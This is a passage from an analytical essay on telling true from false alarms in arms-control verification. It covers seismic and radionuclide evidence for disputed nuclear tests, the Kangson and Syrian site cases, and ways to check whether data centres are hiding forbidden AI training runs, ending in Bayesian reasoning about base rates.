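These methods work well for an event like the one near Semnan, in northern Iran, on 5 October 2024. Its magnitude was about 4.5, similar to that of North Korea's 2009 test, which had a yield of several thousand tons of TNT. Iran had fired missiles at Israel four days earlier, and people on social media wrongly announced that it had tested a nuclear weapon. The event was an earthquake, with strong S-waves and first ground movements that fitted one block of crust sliding up over another, which is common where Arabia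 pushes into Asia. The timing was not good evidence of a test, because Iran has dozens of earthquakes this strong in an ordinary year, so one is likely to follow any political crisis within weeks.

### The tremor under the Kara Sea

In the Russian case, the suspicion came from a government and the signal was weaker. On 16 August 1997, stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested bombs. Russia had signed the treaty banning nuclear tests less than a year before. American officials already knew of activity at the test site, and some told reporters that the event looked like an explosion. A well-buried bomb would have needed a yield of roughly 100 tons to produce a tremor of that size.

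Independent seismologists, including Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia University, reached a different conclusion from publicly available recordings. The event was under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the test site. Judging by past Soviet tests, its S-waves were much too strong for a nuclear explosion. A smaller tremor followed about four hours later, as an aftershock would.

In November the CIA announced that the event had not been nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site. That amounts to a retraction by the US government, although the accusation had reached the public through unnamed officials. The activity and the tremor were both real, but the officials had wrongly connected them.

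### Gas from a test nobody felt

Lars-Erik De Geer, a physicist at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, raised the North Korean alarm. Between 13 and 23 May 2010, four monitoring stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia had picked up radioactive xenon or the substances it decays into. In *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010* (2012), he inferred from these detections that there had been a nuclear explosion.

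His best evidence was barium-140 on an air filter in Okinawa. It forms from xenon-140, which has a half-life of 13.6 seconds. A reactor accident would normally release iodine and tellurium too, but the filter held neither. Something had therefore separated the xenon from the other debris within seconds. An underground explosion could do that, because the gas would escape through cracks while the rock trapped nearly everything else.

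De Geer also used the barium to estimate a date. It decays into lanthanum-140, so the proportion of lanthanum rises with time, and he calculated that the explosion had happened between 10 May and the end of 11 May. But without a correction for gamma rays that hit the detector simultaneously, the calculated interval would have begun three and a half days later.

De Geer had trouble explaining the xenon detected at the South Korean station. It was too fresh to have come from an ordinary power reactor, but it lacked one form that a recent explosion should have produced. He suggested that North Korea had carried out an earlier test in the same chamber in April, and that xenon left over from that test had distorted the proportions. This seemed consistent with a North Korean newspaper's report on 12 May that the country's scientists had achieved nuclear fusion on 15 April.

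He inferred the yield from the lack of a seismic signal. He understood that an explosion of up to 50 tons could escape detection, or up to 200 tons if a cavity around the bomb muffled it by a factor of four. According to slides by Richards (2015), the 50-ton limit depended on advice given in a telephone call to NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute. Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010* then reported explosions "in the range of 50-200 tonnes", presenting two upper limits as an estimated range.

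Jeffrey Lewis wrote in 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (2015) that a pair of undetected tests in one chamber was an extraordinarily artificial explanation. De Geer replied in 38 North the following month that the two-test scenario was his biggest mistake "from a credibility point of view" but still a valid hypothesis. By then he had a simpler explanation for the odd proportions. A single test could have produced them if hardening rock in the cooling cavity trapped antimony and tellurium that would otherwise have decayed into more xenon. He revised the scenario but did not retract the claim. He also cited Wright's *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010* (2013), which modeled the winds separately and, by De Geer's account, found no alternative source.

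### A search that ended nine minutes too soon

The 50-ton limit was much too high for this site. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, searched the records of a station at Mudanjiang in China, 370 km north of the test site. They slid its recordings of the 2006 and 2009 tests along the data for the five days De Geer had proposed, looking for a faint copy of the same pattern. This method works for one place on a few past days, if the analyst has a recording of an earlier explosion there, but a monitoring network cannot search the whole world this way.

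They found nothing, and any explosion at the test site could not have exceeded magnitude 1.15 on the April days or 1.39 on 10 and 11 May. They concluded that no well-coupled explosion (one packed tightly into rock) above about a ton had taken place there. As a check, they looked at ten chemical explosions of one or two tons set off by scientists in the region in 1998. A standard detector at Mudanjiang picked up only five, so the one-ton limit depends on the pattern-matching. Richards told State of the Planet (2012) why he had wanted to check the claim: "There could be consequences to a false alarm—you could start a war."

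The search stopped at midnight Greenwich time at the end of 11 May. In 2015 Miao Zhang and Lianxing Wen reported a tremor at 00:08:45 on 12 May 2010. They used Chinese stations 80 to 200 km from the test site, estimated the magnitude at 1.44 and called the event a nuclear test of 2.9 tons, give or take 0.8. To test how well they could locate such a faint event, they scaled down the signal of North Korea's 2013 test by a factor of about 15,000 and added the background noise from 2010, as described in *Electronic Supplement to Seismological Evidence for a Low-Yield Nuclear Test*.

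Their yield is much less certain than it looks. Kim, Richards and colleagues, in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*, set out the calculation, which starts from a formula for tests at Novaya Zemlya of at least 1,000 tons:

Magnitude = 4.25 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

For a magnitude of 1.44, this gives only 0.18 tons. Zhang and Wen got a figure about sixteen times higher by assuming that the bomb was 230 metres down, where an explosion this small would produce a weaker signal. The published margin of 0.8 tons is roughly what the error in the magnitude alone would produce. It leaves out uncertainty about the depth and about applying the formula to an explosion hundreds of times smaller than those it was based on. Kim and colleagues put the yield of such an explosion at about a ton, uncertain by perhaps a factor of five.

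Zhang and Wen's tremor gave De Geer the seismic event he had lacked, but it looked like a 3-ton explosion. He now estimated that the escaped gas alone represented about 20 tons of nuclear yield, and the whole explosion perhaps 100 tons. Both figures could be right only if the bomb had gone off in a cavity that muffled the signal by a factor of more than thirty. De Geer thought a chamber of 3,000 cubic metres would be enough, and that North Korea could dig one without attracting attention.

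Other evidence did little to settle the question. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) reviewed satellite images without reaching a conclusion. It also noted that the first media report of the fusion announcement came more than seven hours before the tremor. De Geer disputed that timing on the word of a Reuters reporter, but he called the announcement the weakest link in his argument.

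### Why the difference fades in small events

Kim and colleagues tried to determine whether the tremor was an explosion. They compared 12 known earthquakes with 12 known explosions, all recorded at Mudanjiang, to find the frequencies at which the ratio of P-waves to S-waves best separated the two groups. Between 6 and 9 vibrations a second, the ratio in the vertical records averaged about 0.6 for earthquakes and 3.2 for explosions. They used this ratio to build a scoring rule that should misclassify about 1 per cent of events.

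They then applied the rule to the tremor, using stations that had also recorded the 2006 and 2009 tests. The two tests scored as explosions and the tremor as an earthquake. The tremor also scored as an earthquake with the ratios Zhang and Wen had published. Muffling didn't help De Geer's case, because an explosion in the middle of a cavity should have an even higher ratio than one packed into rock. They also placed the tremor 4 to 10 km from the 2009 test, while Zhang and Wen had placed it within 1 km.

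The method is harder to apply at magnitude 1.5. Each one-unit drop in magnitude makes the signal ten times weaker, so noise from wind, traffic and machinery hides parts of it. At one of the best stations, the tremor's S-waves were weaker than the noise at 11 to 12 vibrations a second. Only nearby stations record anything, so seismologists can compare the ground's first movement from only a few directions. They also have to rely on fast vibrations, which rock absorbs unevenly, so a rule that works at one station may fail at another. There are also far more small earthquakes and quarry blasts that could be mistaken for a test.

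Kim and colleagues had trouble applying one station's rule for telling explosions from earthquakes to data from another. Mudanjiang had no usable recording of the tremor because waves from another event arrived at the same moment, so they had to apply its rule to recordings from elsewhere. When they tested the rule on events recorded by a temporary network, it misclassified two explosions as earthquakes. A rule built from the temporary network's data did worse at Mudanjiang, where it misclassified about half the earthquakes as explosions. They attributed the errors to poor recordings and too few examples, and wrote that they had no "rigorous evidence" that the tremor was an earthquake.

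*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) uses data from the same Chinese network as Kim and colleagues but reaches the opposite conclusion. It builds separate reference groups of earthquakes and explosions, then places the tremor within 2 km of the 2009 test and classifies it as a small explosion. It argues that seismologists should judge such events station by station, which is a reasonable response to the trouble Kim and colleagues had.

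| Source | Evidence | Magnitude | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Geer, 2012 | Radioactive gas and the lack of a seismic signal | None recorded | Test of under 50 tons, or up to 200 if muffled |
| Schaff and colleagues, 2012 | One station, five days | At most 1.15 in April and 1.39 in May | No well-coupled explosion above about a ton |
| Zhang and Wen, 2015 | Several closer stations | 1.44 | Test of 2.9 tons |
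| De Geer, 2015 | Estimated size of the gas leak | 1.44, from Zhang and Wen | Muffled test of perhaps 100 tons |
| Kim and colleagues | Ratio of P-waves to S-waves | About 1.5 | Probably an earthquake |
| *Reexamination*, 2025 | Wave ratios and matching waveforms | Small | Small explosion |

The tremor may also be irrelevant. Even if it was an earthquake, none of the seismic work explains the gas. The claim of a test in May 2010 has therefore been neither confirmed nor shown to be a false alarm.

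### Signs that a data centre is running

An analyst monitoring a data centre first needs to establish whether the chips are running. Ordinary satellite images are poor evidence of this. The Federation of American Scientists points out that, once construction ends, little activity may be visible beyond vehicles, which show only that staff are probably there. An analyst can count the fans on a cooling tower but can't see how fast they are turning. Vapour above the towers on a cold day would show that they are releasing heat, but a lack of vapour on a warm day would be very weak evidence that they aren't.

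Thermal images are better, because a working hall has to shed its heat. A satellite with an infrared sensor might pick up warm roofs, chillers or transformers. The company SatVu launched HotSat-2 on 30 March 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which the Federation calls unusually sharp for a thermal satellite. Even at that resolution, one of the 5.5-metre fans at Google's Omaha site would cover only about two pixels. Such an image could probably show whether a hall is busy or idle. Estimating megawatts from the temperature is harder, because the temperature also depends on the weather and on how much air the fans are moving.

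Electricity records, when an analyst can get them, give a more reliable figure. A hall that draws 100 MW all month is certainly running something, but a monthly total doesn't show what it is running.

### The turbines in Memphis

One accusation about activity at an AI site did hold up, concerning the generators outside xAI's Colossus data centre. The company had sought approval for 15 gas turbines, but an aerial photograph taken on 31 March 2025 showed 35. The photograph was taken for the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group opposed to the turbines.

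The site had 35 turbines, but that didn't show how many were running. Memphis's mayor said only 15 were switched on and the others were in storage. The group then had thermal images taken from the air, which showed that 33 were hot. The images tested the mayor's explanation directly, because a turbine in storage should not give off heat.

The number of turbines was clearer than whether they were all legal. The Federation of American Scientists describes the extra turbines as a clear violation of xAI's permits, but county officials held that temporary turbines needed no permit in their first year. xAI began removing turbines after the complaints, and in July 2025 it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October showed 12, which is within the limit, although an ordinary photograph can't show how many were running.

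The accusation was easy to check because the turbines stood outdoors, where anyone in an aircraft could count them, and the number 15 was public. Nobody had to estimate how many chips the hall contained or guess what they were computing. An AI agreement that limited generators or cooling units would be easier for outsiders to monitor than one that limited the number of operations in a training run, though it would also restrict a lot of harmless computing.

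### Telling training from inference

Training and inference use power differently. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, stop to exchange results and start again, so their power use rises and falls in unison every few seconds. This may continue for weeks, with brief pauses to save progress. An inference service that answers customers' questions is busier in the day than at night, and its chips don't all pause at once.

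This difference is mostly invisible from outside. A thermal image captures a single moment, and a monthly electricity bill averages out the rapid swings. Hourly records might still show the daily rhythm, but an operator can fill the quiet hours with inference that nobody is waiting for, such as processing documents or writing practice problems for another model. Operators also have innocent reasons to hide the swings. Sudden changes in load can damage grid equipment, so some operators install batteries or run pointless calculations on idle chips to keep the load level.

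The two activities also overlap. Reinforcement learning is now a large part of how developers train their best models. A model produces many answers and then learns from the ones that score well. Producing the answers is inference, and it can take up most of the computing. A site that did only this part would look like one serving customers, even to someone measuring its power use.

Inside a cooperative site, the power meters and probes described earlier work much better. Nvidia's chips also report their power use, temperature and memory traffic. In 2026 a classifier that read these reports once a second identified training with 98.2 per cent accuracy when operators behaved honestly. A dishonest operator could forge the reports, because the operator controls the software that produces them.

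In all these tests, the researchers knew what each chip was doing. Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected power use to be a poor guide when a well-resourced government was trying to deceive inspectors. They thought it might become workable if inspectors could briefly see the operator's code, because that would give them correctly labelled examples from the same machines. Schaff and colleagues had the same advantage when they used recordings of earlier nuclear tests at a site to search for a small one there. Kim and colleagues' difficulties suggest that a rule learned on one data centre's chips may need retesting before anyone trusts it at another.

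### What inspectors could do inside

Network traffic may be harder to disguise than power use. Chips that train a model together must exchange updates to its parameters, while chips serving customers mainly send out text. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups.

A rough calculation shows why this could work. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so one full exchange of updates would total about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. Over a connection limited to one megabyte a second, that would take nearly eight days, whereas an ordinary training run exchanges updates every few seconds or minutes. The same connection could carry hundreds of thousands of words a second.

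Developers can compress the updates or exchange them less often, so the limit would need revising as those methods improve. A single group of 128 H100-equivalents could also train a model by itself. On the assumptions used for the thresholds above, it would take about seven and a half months to reach 10^24 FLOP, the threshold of the strictest proposed ban, and about 600 years to reach 10^27. The method is therefore far more useful for the looser bans.

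Inspectors could also audit how the chips are used. In Scher and Thiergart's version, the operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors rerun a sample to check the entries. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Ten thousand H100-equivalents provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 700,000 of them. To rule out such a run in that month, inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of the chip-hours. They would also have to continue the audit in later months, because an operator could spread a run over several months.

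Rerunning jobs means giving inspectors the operator's code and data, which may be valuable secrets. Scher and Thiergart propose rerunning the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the secrets, but admit that building one would be difficult. Probes could also expose secrets, since researchers have used chips' electromagnetic emissions to work out the design of the model running on them.

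## Testing the innocent explanation as hard as the accusation

Like an accusation, an innocent explanation of a site can be wrong. In 2020 a former IAEA official argued that a suspected uranium enrichment plant at Kangson, near North Korea's capital, was probably a workshop. Four years later, North Korea published photographs of a hall full of centrifuges, and analysts matched them to Kangson. An analyst can test the accusation and the innocent explanation equally hard by writing down what each predicts, then looking for evidence where the predictions differ.

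### Kangson

David Albright, the Institute's president, raised the alarm in May 2018. In *Revisiting Kangsong*, Albright (2018) writes that he had discussed the site with government officials for several months before deciding to make it public. After the *Washington Post* reported the story, Jeffrey Lewis's team searched for the plant. According to the Middlebury Institute, Ankit Panda, a journalist at *The Diplomat*, confirmed with US intelligence sources in July that the team had found the right place.

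The Diplomat (2018) argued that the site suited enrichment. Large lorries visited regularly, and the main hall seemed to have an opening big enough for them. A centrifuge plant needs deliveries of uranium hexafluoride, the gas it spins, and has to remove the leftover depleted uranium. The site's good transport links would help with both.

Others doubted the claim because of the site's location, about 5 km from the official birthplace of Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder. People driving out of Pyongyang would probably pass the site. 38 North's *Much Ado About Kangson* (2018) acknowledged that the site had some features of a plant making weapons material, but said its setting suggested another purpose. The two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same location. Neither the location nor the lorries could settle the question, because any large factory benefits from a good road.

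In December 2020, Olli Heinonen, the former IAEA official who had also criticised the claims about Myanmar, made a more technical case in 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant*, arguing that the site lacked the infrastructure for enrichment. The Hill's *North Korean plant may be building nuclear components, report finds* quotes his view that the site was "more consistent with a plant that could manufacture components for centrifuges". He still thought Kangson was probably part of the enrichment programme.

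Heinonen's explanation and Albright's therefore predicted nearly the same things: a large hall, lorries, secrecy and links to the programme. They differed on what stood inside the hall and whether uranium ever arrived there, and satellites could show neither. The missing infrastructure was some evidence for a workshop. But Heinonen acknowledged in his own article that enrichment plants have few distinctive features and give few visible signs that they are running. If so, the hall's unremarkable appearance was weak evidence against an enrichment plant.

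In early 2024 workers began an extension at Kangson, and satellite images showed its floor plan. NK News suggested that it could make room for more centrifuges. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea's Kangson Facility* (2024) disagreed, because the rooms looked too small for a centrifuge hall, and predicted storage, workshops or offices instead. The floor plan was a better test than the lorries, since a centrifuge hall and a row of offices should be laid out differently, but it seems to have led to the wrong conclusion.

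On 13 September 2024 North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un inspecting centrifuges. Lewis's colleagues and NK Pro, a specialist news service, compared them with satellite images and concluded that Kim was probably at Kangson, according to NK Pro's *North Korea appears to confirm existence of second uranium enrichment plant* (2024). They matched the photographs to both the older building and the extension. Daily NK reported that some experts still thought Kim might have visited Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear centre, or a third site.

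In 2025 the IAEA also described Kangson as an enrichment plant. The agency has had no inspectors in North Korea since 2009 and relies on satellite images and information from governments, so its statements are not a fully independent check. The photographs can't show what was in the hall in 2020. North Korea might have made components there and installed centrifuges later, although The Diplomat reported that enrichment had gone on for more than a decade by 2018.

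If Kangson is an enrichment plant, dismissing it would have left a lot of bomb material out of the count. In June 2025 Arms Control Wonk estimated that the site probably holds 3,936 centrifuges and can produce about 70 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for nearly three bombs at 25 kg each.

### Wind turbines or missile silos

The innocent explanation for the Chinese silo fields found in 2021 was much weaker. Some Chinese commentators said the pits in the desert were foundations for wind turbines. The idea had some plausibility because one of the fields was in Gansu province, which has some of the world's largest wind farms, and because turbine foundations and missile silos both start as round holes with access roads between them.

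The inflatable domes over the pits revealed the silo fields, and they were hard to reconcile with a wind farm. Korda explains that they protected the silos from desert weather and hid the work from satellites. Turbine builders might want to shelter wet concrete, but they would have no reason to copy the covers that the missile force was using at its training area.

The layout was also wrong for turbines. The pits were about 3 km apart in an almost regular grid. Developers usually place large turbines within about a kilometre of one another, because longer distances require more road and cable, and arrange them to suit the wind and terrain. Missile forces have a reason to spread silos out, because they don't want one warhead to be able to destroy two.

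The clearest test between the two explanations was what would be built next. On a wind farm, towers normally go up within months of the foundations, and their long shadows make them easy to see from space. No towers appeared over the pits, and the Pentagon later reported that China had loaded missiles into some of the silos. Anyone who accepted the wind-farm explanation would have missed 320 silos, more than twice as many as Russia has in operation.

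### The reactor nobody noticed

Open-source analysts missed Syria's reactor near Deir ez-Zor (Dair Alzour in IAEA documents, and often called Al-Kibar). The public learned of it only after Israel bombed it in September 2007, as the Associated Press reported in *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026).

Syria had hidden or left out most of the features that normally identify a reactor. In *Is the facility at Qusayr, Syria an underground nuclear facility?*, Albright, Burkhard and colleagues describe how Syria built the reactor partly underground, with no visible security fence. From above, the building could have passed for a factory. Syria had also buried the cooling system, and an unfinished reactor gives off no heat. An analyst who required a fence, cooling towers and a plume of vapour would have dismissed the site.

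The decisive evidence included photographs taken inside the building. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) repeats a report by the writer David Makovsky that Israeli agents entered a Vienna residence in March 2007 and copied the photographs and other files from the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's atomic energy commission. American officials later said that they had long suspected North Korea of helping Syria with nuclear work, but identified the building only in 2007.

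Syria said the site was not nuclear. When IAEA inspectors found uranium particles there in 2008, Syria said they came from Israeli munitions. Inspectors could test that explanation because weapons makers use depleted uranium, which differs from the natural uranium that fuels a reactor of this kind. The IAEA concluded that the particles' composition did not fit Syria's account, but Othman rejected the finding.

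Robert Kelley, who had accused Myanmar of seeking the bomb, was among the doubters in the Syrian case. In a comment for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, he argued that analysts had ignored or misread important evidence in satellite images, and noted others' concerns about the sampling. He also pointed to a nearby facility that shared many characteristics with part of the bombed site. If nobody calls that facility a reactor, the shared characteristics are weak evidence that the bombed site was one.

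SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* examines the pumps. A new pump house had appeared near the building by 2007, and the IAEA judged that it had enough electricity to pump cooling water for a 25 MWt reactor. By the calculation used for Khushab, such a reactor could make about 5 kg of plutonium a year, enough for one weapon. But pumps of that size could have served something else, so the electricity supply shows only that a reactor was possible.

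If Kelley was right, excavation should have found no reactor cooling system, and Syria should have had no reactor fuel. Zappei (2026) reports in *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* that in August 2026 excavators working for Syria's new government uncovered cooling infrastructure that the IAEA found consistent with a reactor. Murphy (2026) reports in *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* that inspectors confirmed about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal at a connected site, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. Syria had made the fuel itself. Inspectors also visited a store of graphite, which slows neutrons in this type of reactor.

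Fifty-five tonnes of fuel rods are of little use without a reactor, and the buried cooling system links that reactor to the building Israel bombed. Kelley's doubt about the building is now very hard to defend, though he may have been right that some of the early arguments were poor. The IAEA's board voted unanimously in September to end the investigation, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria's Past Secret Nuclear Activities*.

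### Uranium at Marj as-Sultan

The reactor needed a source of fuel. In 2008 the IAEA reported that governments had told it about three other sites connected to the reactor, but it did not name them. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* named them in February 2011, in an article by Paul-Anton Krüger, who later found the builder of the Al-Hasakah mill. One of the sites was Marj as-Sultan, 15 km east of Damascus, where Syria had allegedly converted uranium ore concentrate (yellowcake) into uranium tetrafluoride.

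According to NTI's *Marj as-Sultan Uranium Conversion Facility*, the newspaper had obtained photographs, supposedly from inside the plant, of reaction vessels, a scrubber and other chemical equipment. Like the vessels in Myanmar, such equipment can have other uses. The Institute for Science and International Security, which published the location in *Satellite Image Shows Suspected Uranium Conversion Plant in Syria*, found construction work in images from July 2008. The IAEA had also seen landscaping and the removal of large containers at one of the three sites. Syria might have been cleaning up before an inspection, or altering a military base.

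Syria said Marj as-Sultan was a non-nuclear military site, and satellite images did show a military storage depot there. But a depot and a conversion plant can share a site, so the depot did not rule out a conversion plant. Swabs could test the accusation, because storing ordinary weapons would not be expected to leave particles of chemically processed natural uranium.

Inspectors took samples in 2024, while Assad was still in power. In September 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said that samples from one of the three sites contained many natural uranium particles produced by human activity, according to Shetty (2025). Some were consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. Grossi did not name the site, but Stricker and Sharawi identify it as Marj as-Sultan in *Turning a Page on Syria's Proliferation Past*. Uranium oxide is made at an earlier stage than the tetrafluoride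 in the original allegation, so the particles support the main accusation without confirming every step.

There were also good reasons to doubt reports about Syria's uranium. In January 2013 an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment (2013) asked a website for the five rebel videos behind its story that uranium was at a chemical weapons site north of Damascus. The website's managers could not find the videos and sent a link to someone else's article about them. The analyst was right to reject that evidence, but Syria did have a large hidden stock of uranium. Inspectors eventually confirmed 73 tonnes, more than the 50 tonnes outsiders had suspected.

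### Qusayr and "Site 99"

In January 2015 the German magazine *Der Spiegel* made a more ambitious claim about the missing fuel. Citing Western intelligence agencies, it reported that Syria had moved about 8,000 fuel rods to an underground site near Qusayr, 2 km from the Lebanese border, and had very likely built a new reactor or enrichment plant there. It said spies had intercepted a Hezbollah official talking about the "atomic factory". It also said an ordinary weapons store wouldn't need the site's deep well, which was supposedly connected to a lake 4 km away.

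The Federation of American Scientists' *A Dossier Pertaining to a der Spiegel Report* (2015) collects the images and the first reactions. The site was absent in June 2008 and visible by September 2009, which fits the magazine's construction date but doesn't show what the site was for. In *The Christian Science Monitor*, Nicholas Blanford reported that the site's five bunkers matched those at many Syrian military bases, and that *Jane's Intelligence Review* had described it in 2012 as a possible missile store. Albright saw nothing "distinctively nuclear".

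Blanford's most compelling reason for doubt was that Israel had not bombed the site. That argument assumes Israel knew what was inside and would have attacked any nuclear facility it found. In *A Syrian Nuclear Snapshot*, Asculai and Landau (2015) were more careful. They thought that the technical evidence was too thin for a firm conclusion but that Syria's record of deception justified investigating, and they suggested checking the site for heat.

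In March 2018 Albright and his colleagues checked *Der Spiegel*'s claims one at a time. They confirmed the guard house, the five other buildings and a power line. A probable drilling rig had stood where the magazine placed the well. Somebody had spread white limestone from the excavation along the valley and covered it with brown earth. All of this was as consistent with a weapons store hidden from Israeli aircraft as with a nuclear plant. They could not confirm the reported fuel rods or the pipe to the lake.

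Albright and colleagues also suggested that a reactor there might draw groundwater for cooling and pump it back underground, as a small American reactor in Alaska had done. This is possible, but it makes the accusation harder to test. If neither a reactor with hidden cooling nor a weapons store would have visible cooling equipment, the absence of that equipment isn't evidence for one over the other. Albright and colleagues called the public evidence inconclusive and recommended an inspection.

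Israel bombed Qusayr in early October 2024. Its military said it had hit a 3.5 km tunnel that Hezbollah used to smuggle Iranian weapons into Lebanon. Such a tunnel should have another entrance across the border, which there was no reason to expect at a nuclear site. Albright and Faragasso (2024), in *Al Qusayr Destroyed*, found a second bombed building, 3.1 km away in Lebanon and set into a hillside, and judged from the terrain that a tunnel between the two was feasible. They considered the Israeli account credible but did not rule out that the site had also stored nuclear material.

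*Der Spiegel*'s claim about a reactor or enrichment plant at Qusayr is unproven and probably a false alarm, though the magazine does not appear to have retracted the story. Syria did have tonnes of fuel rods, but that doesn't show they were ever at Qusayr. Inspectors found them outside Damascus, and nobody has published a record of where Syria kept them in 2015.

A report from August 2026 describes a similar site but doesn't confirm the claim. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described a secret Syrian location called "Site 99", where officials said the Assad government had stored yellowcake and leftovers from the reactor project. Israel had bombed its entrances, as it had at Qusayr, but the officials dated that attack to shortly after Assad's fall in December 2024, two months after the strike on Qusayr. Israel could have bombed one site twice, so the dates don't prove that the two are different, but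 they give no reason to connect them.

Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) mentions Site 99 but does not give its location or identify it with either of the stores that inspectors saw. Stricker and Sharawi found it unclear whether inspectors visited Site 99 that month. The Alma Center, an Israeli research organisation, knew of a missile site near Hama called "Project 99", but says in *Syria* that it cannot tell whether the two are the same. Until somebody publishes a location, Site 99 has no bearing on the claim about Qusayr.

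### If an operator says it is mining cryptocurrency

Suppose a company builds a 100 MW site in a country that has joined one of the proposed AI agreements, and an analyst accuses the company of hiding a training run. The site could hold about 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in nine or ten months. The company replies that it is mining cryptocurrency. In either case, we would expect to see a large hall, a substation, heavy power use day and night, a warm roof, fences and an owner reluctant to answer questions, so documenting all of these would not help the analyst tell which explanation is true.

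The cost of the equipment would be much more informative. At an assumed $25,000 each, 100,000 AI chips would cost $2.5 billion. Filling the same site with mining machines that draw 3.5 kW and cost $4,000 each would take about $115 million. Prices change, but a gap of about twentyfold should show up in loans, insurance or customs records. The company could hide its purchases behind other firms, so a lack of records would be weaker evidence of mining than a $2 billion loan would be of AI chips.

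The table shows what the analyst should expect if the company is telling the truth, if it runs an ordinary cloud business (renting general-purpose computers to customers), or if the accusation is right.

| Observation | Cryptocurrency mine | Ordinary cloud | Hidden training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large hall, substation, fences | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| Power use | Steady, often with pauses when electricity is expensive | Steady, perhaps with a daily rhythm | Steady, or made to look so |
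| Cooling | Often walls of fans, sometimes liquid | Chillers or cooling towers | Chillers or cooling towers |
| Cost of equipment | About $115 million | Between the other two | $2.5 billion or more |
| Fast fibre-optic links | Unnecessary | Essential | Useful, but staff can bring in data on disks |
| Outsiders can rent computers there | No | Yes | Possibly, as cover |
| Machines inside | Mostly single-purpose mining machines | Mostly general-purpose processors | AI chips |

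Mining also leaves evidence of how much computing was done. A miner makes guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and anyone can check the successful ones and use them to estimate the total number of guesses. At 20 joules per trillion guesses, a 100 MW mine should make about 5 × 10^18 guesses a second. Inspectors could give the company a new random number to include in its puzzles for a day, so that it could not present old results. A company with another mine elsewhere could still pass off that mine's work as the suspect site's.

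A challenge inspection would settle more. Bitcoin machines can do only one kind of calculation and can't train an AI model, so inspectors who saw the whole hall would know whether it was full of them. They would have to see all of it, because a check of the mine's output could miss AI chips in part of the hall. If the machines' efficiency could be anywhere between 15 and 25 joules per trillion guesses, a 100 MW mine would be expected to make 4 to 6.7 × 10^18 guesses a second. A company could give 10 MW to AI chips and stay within that range. That would power 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to break the strictest proposed ban in three days.

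If the company says instead that the site is a cloud facility, the analyst should ask what kind. General-purpose processors would contradict the accusation, and delivery records or an inspection could confirm that the site holds them. But many cloud companies rent AI chips to customers who train models on them, so the same hall can be both a real cloud facility and a training site. Outsiders could rent a few of the chips and confirm that the business was real without learning what the others were doing. The analyst would need records of the jobs, checked in the way Scher and Thiergart propose, to distinguish a lawful cloud business from one with a forbidden customer.

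## Working out the odds that an alarm is true

An accusation can fit the evidence better than the innocent explanation and still be unlikely. Hidden training runs are probably rare among the many large data centres. If 2 sites in 1,000 hide a run, and a test is right for 95 per cent of the sites that hide one and 95 per cent of those that don't, more than 96 per cent of its alarms will be false.

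The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which is simplest to apply to odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

Odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which here is the share of sites that hide a run. A likelihood ratio of 10 multiplies those odds by ten, a ratio of 0.1 divides them by ten, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

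### A thousand sites and two hidden runs

The numbers in this example are illustrative. An analyst has a list of 1,000 candidate sites, and two of them hide a forbidden training run. The analyst's test flags 95 per cent of the sites with a hidden run and 5 per cent of the others. On average, it sorts the sites like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden run | 1.9 | 0.1 | 2 |
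| No hidden run | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| Total | 51.8 | 948.2 | 1,000 |

Of about 52 flagged sites, about two have a hidden run, so a flagged site has a 3.7 per cent chance of being real. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds start at 2 to 998, or 1 to 499. The likelihood ratio is 95 ÷ 5 = 19, so the odds after the test are 19 to 499, which is a 3.7 per cent chance.

The test flags 95 per cent of the sites that hide a run, but this does not mean that a flagged site is 95 per cent likely to hide one. The test is much better for ruling out a run than for confirming one. A site it does not flag has only about a 1 in 9,500 chance of hiding a run.

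A second test of the same quality multiplies the odds by 19 again if its errors are independent of the first test's. The odds become 361 to 499, a chance of about 42 per cent. A third independent test raises the odds to 6,859 to 499, or about 93 per cent.

Nobody knows the true base rate, and it affects the answer as much as the tests do. The table shows the chance that an alarm about a site is true after the site has failed one, two or three independent tests. In the first row, the chance that the list contains any hidden run is only one in five.

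| Hidden runs expected among 1,000 sites | One test | Two tests | Three tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4% | 7% | 58% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 42% | 93% |
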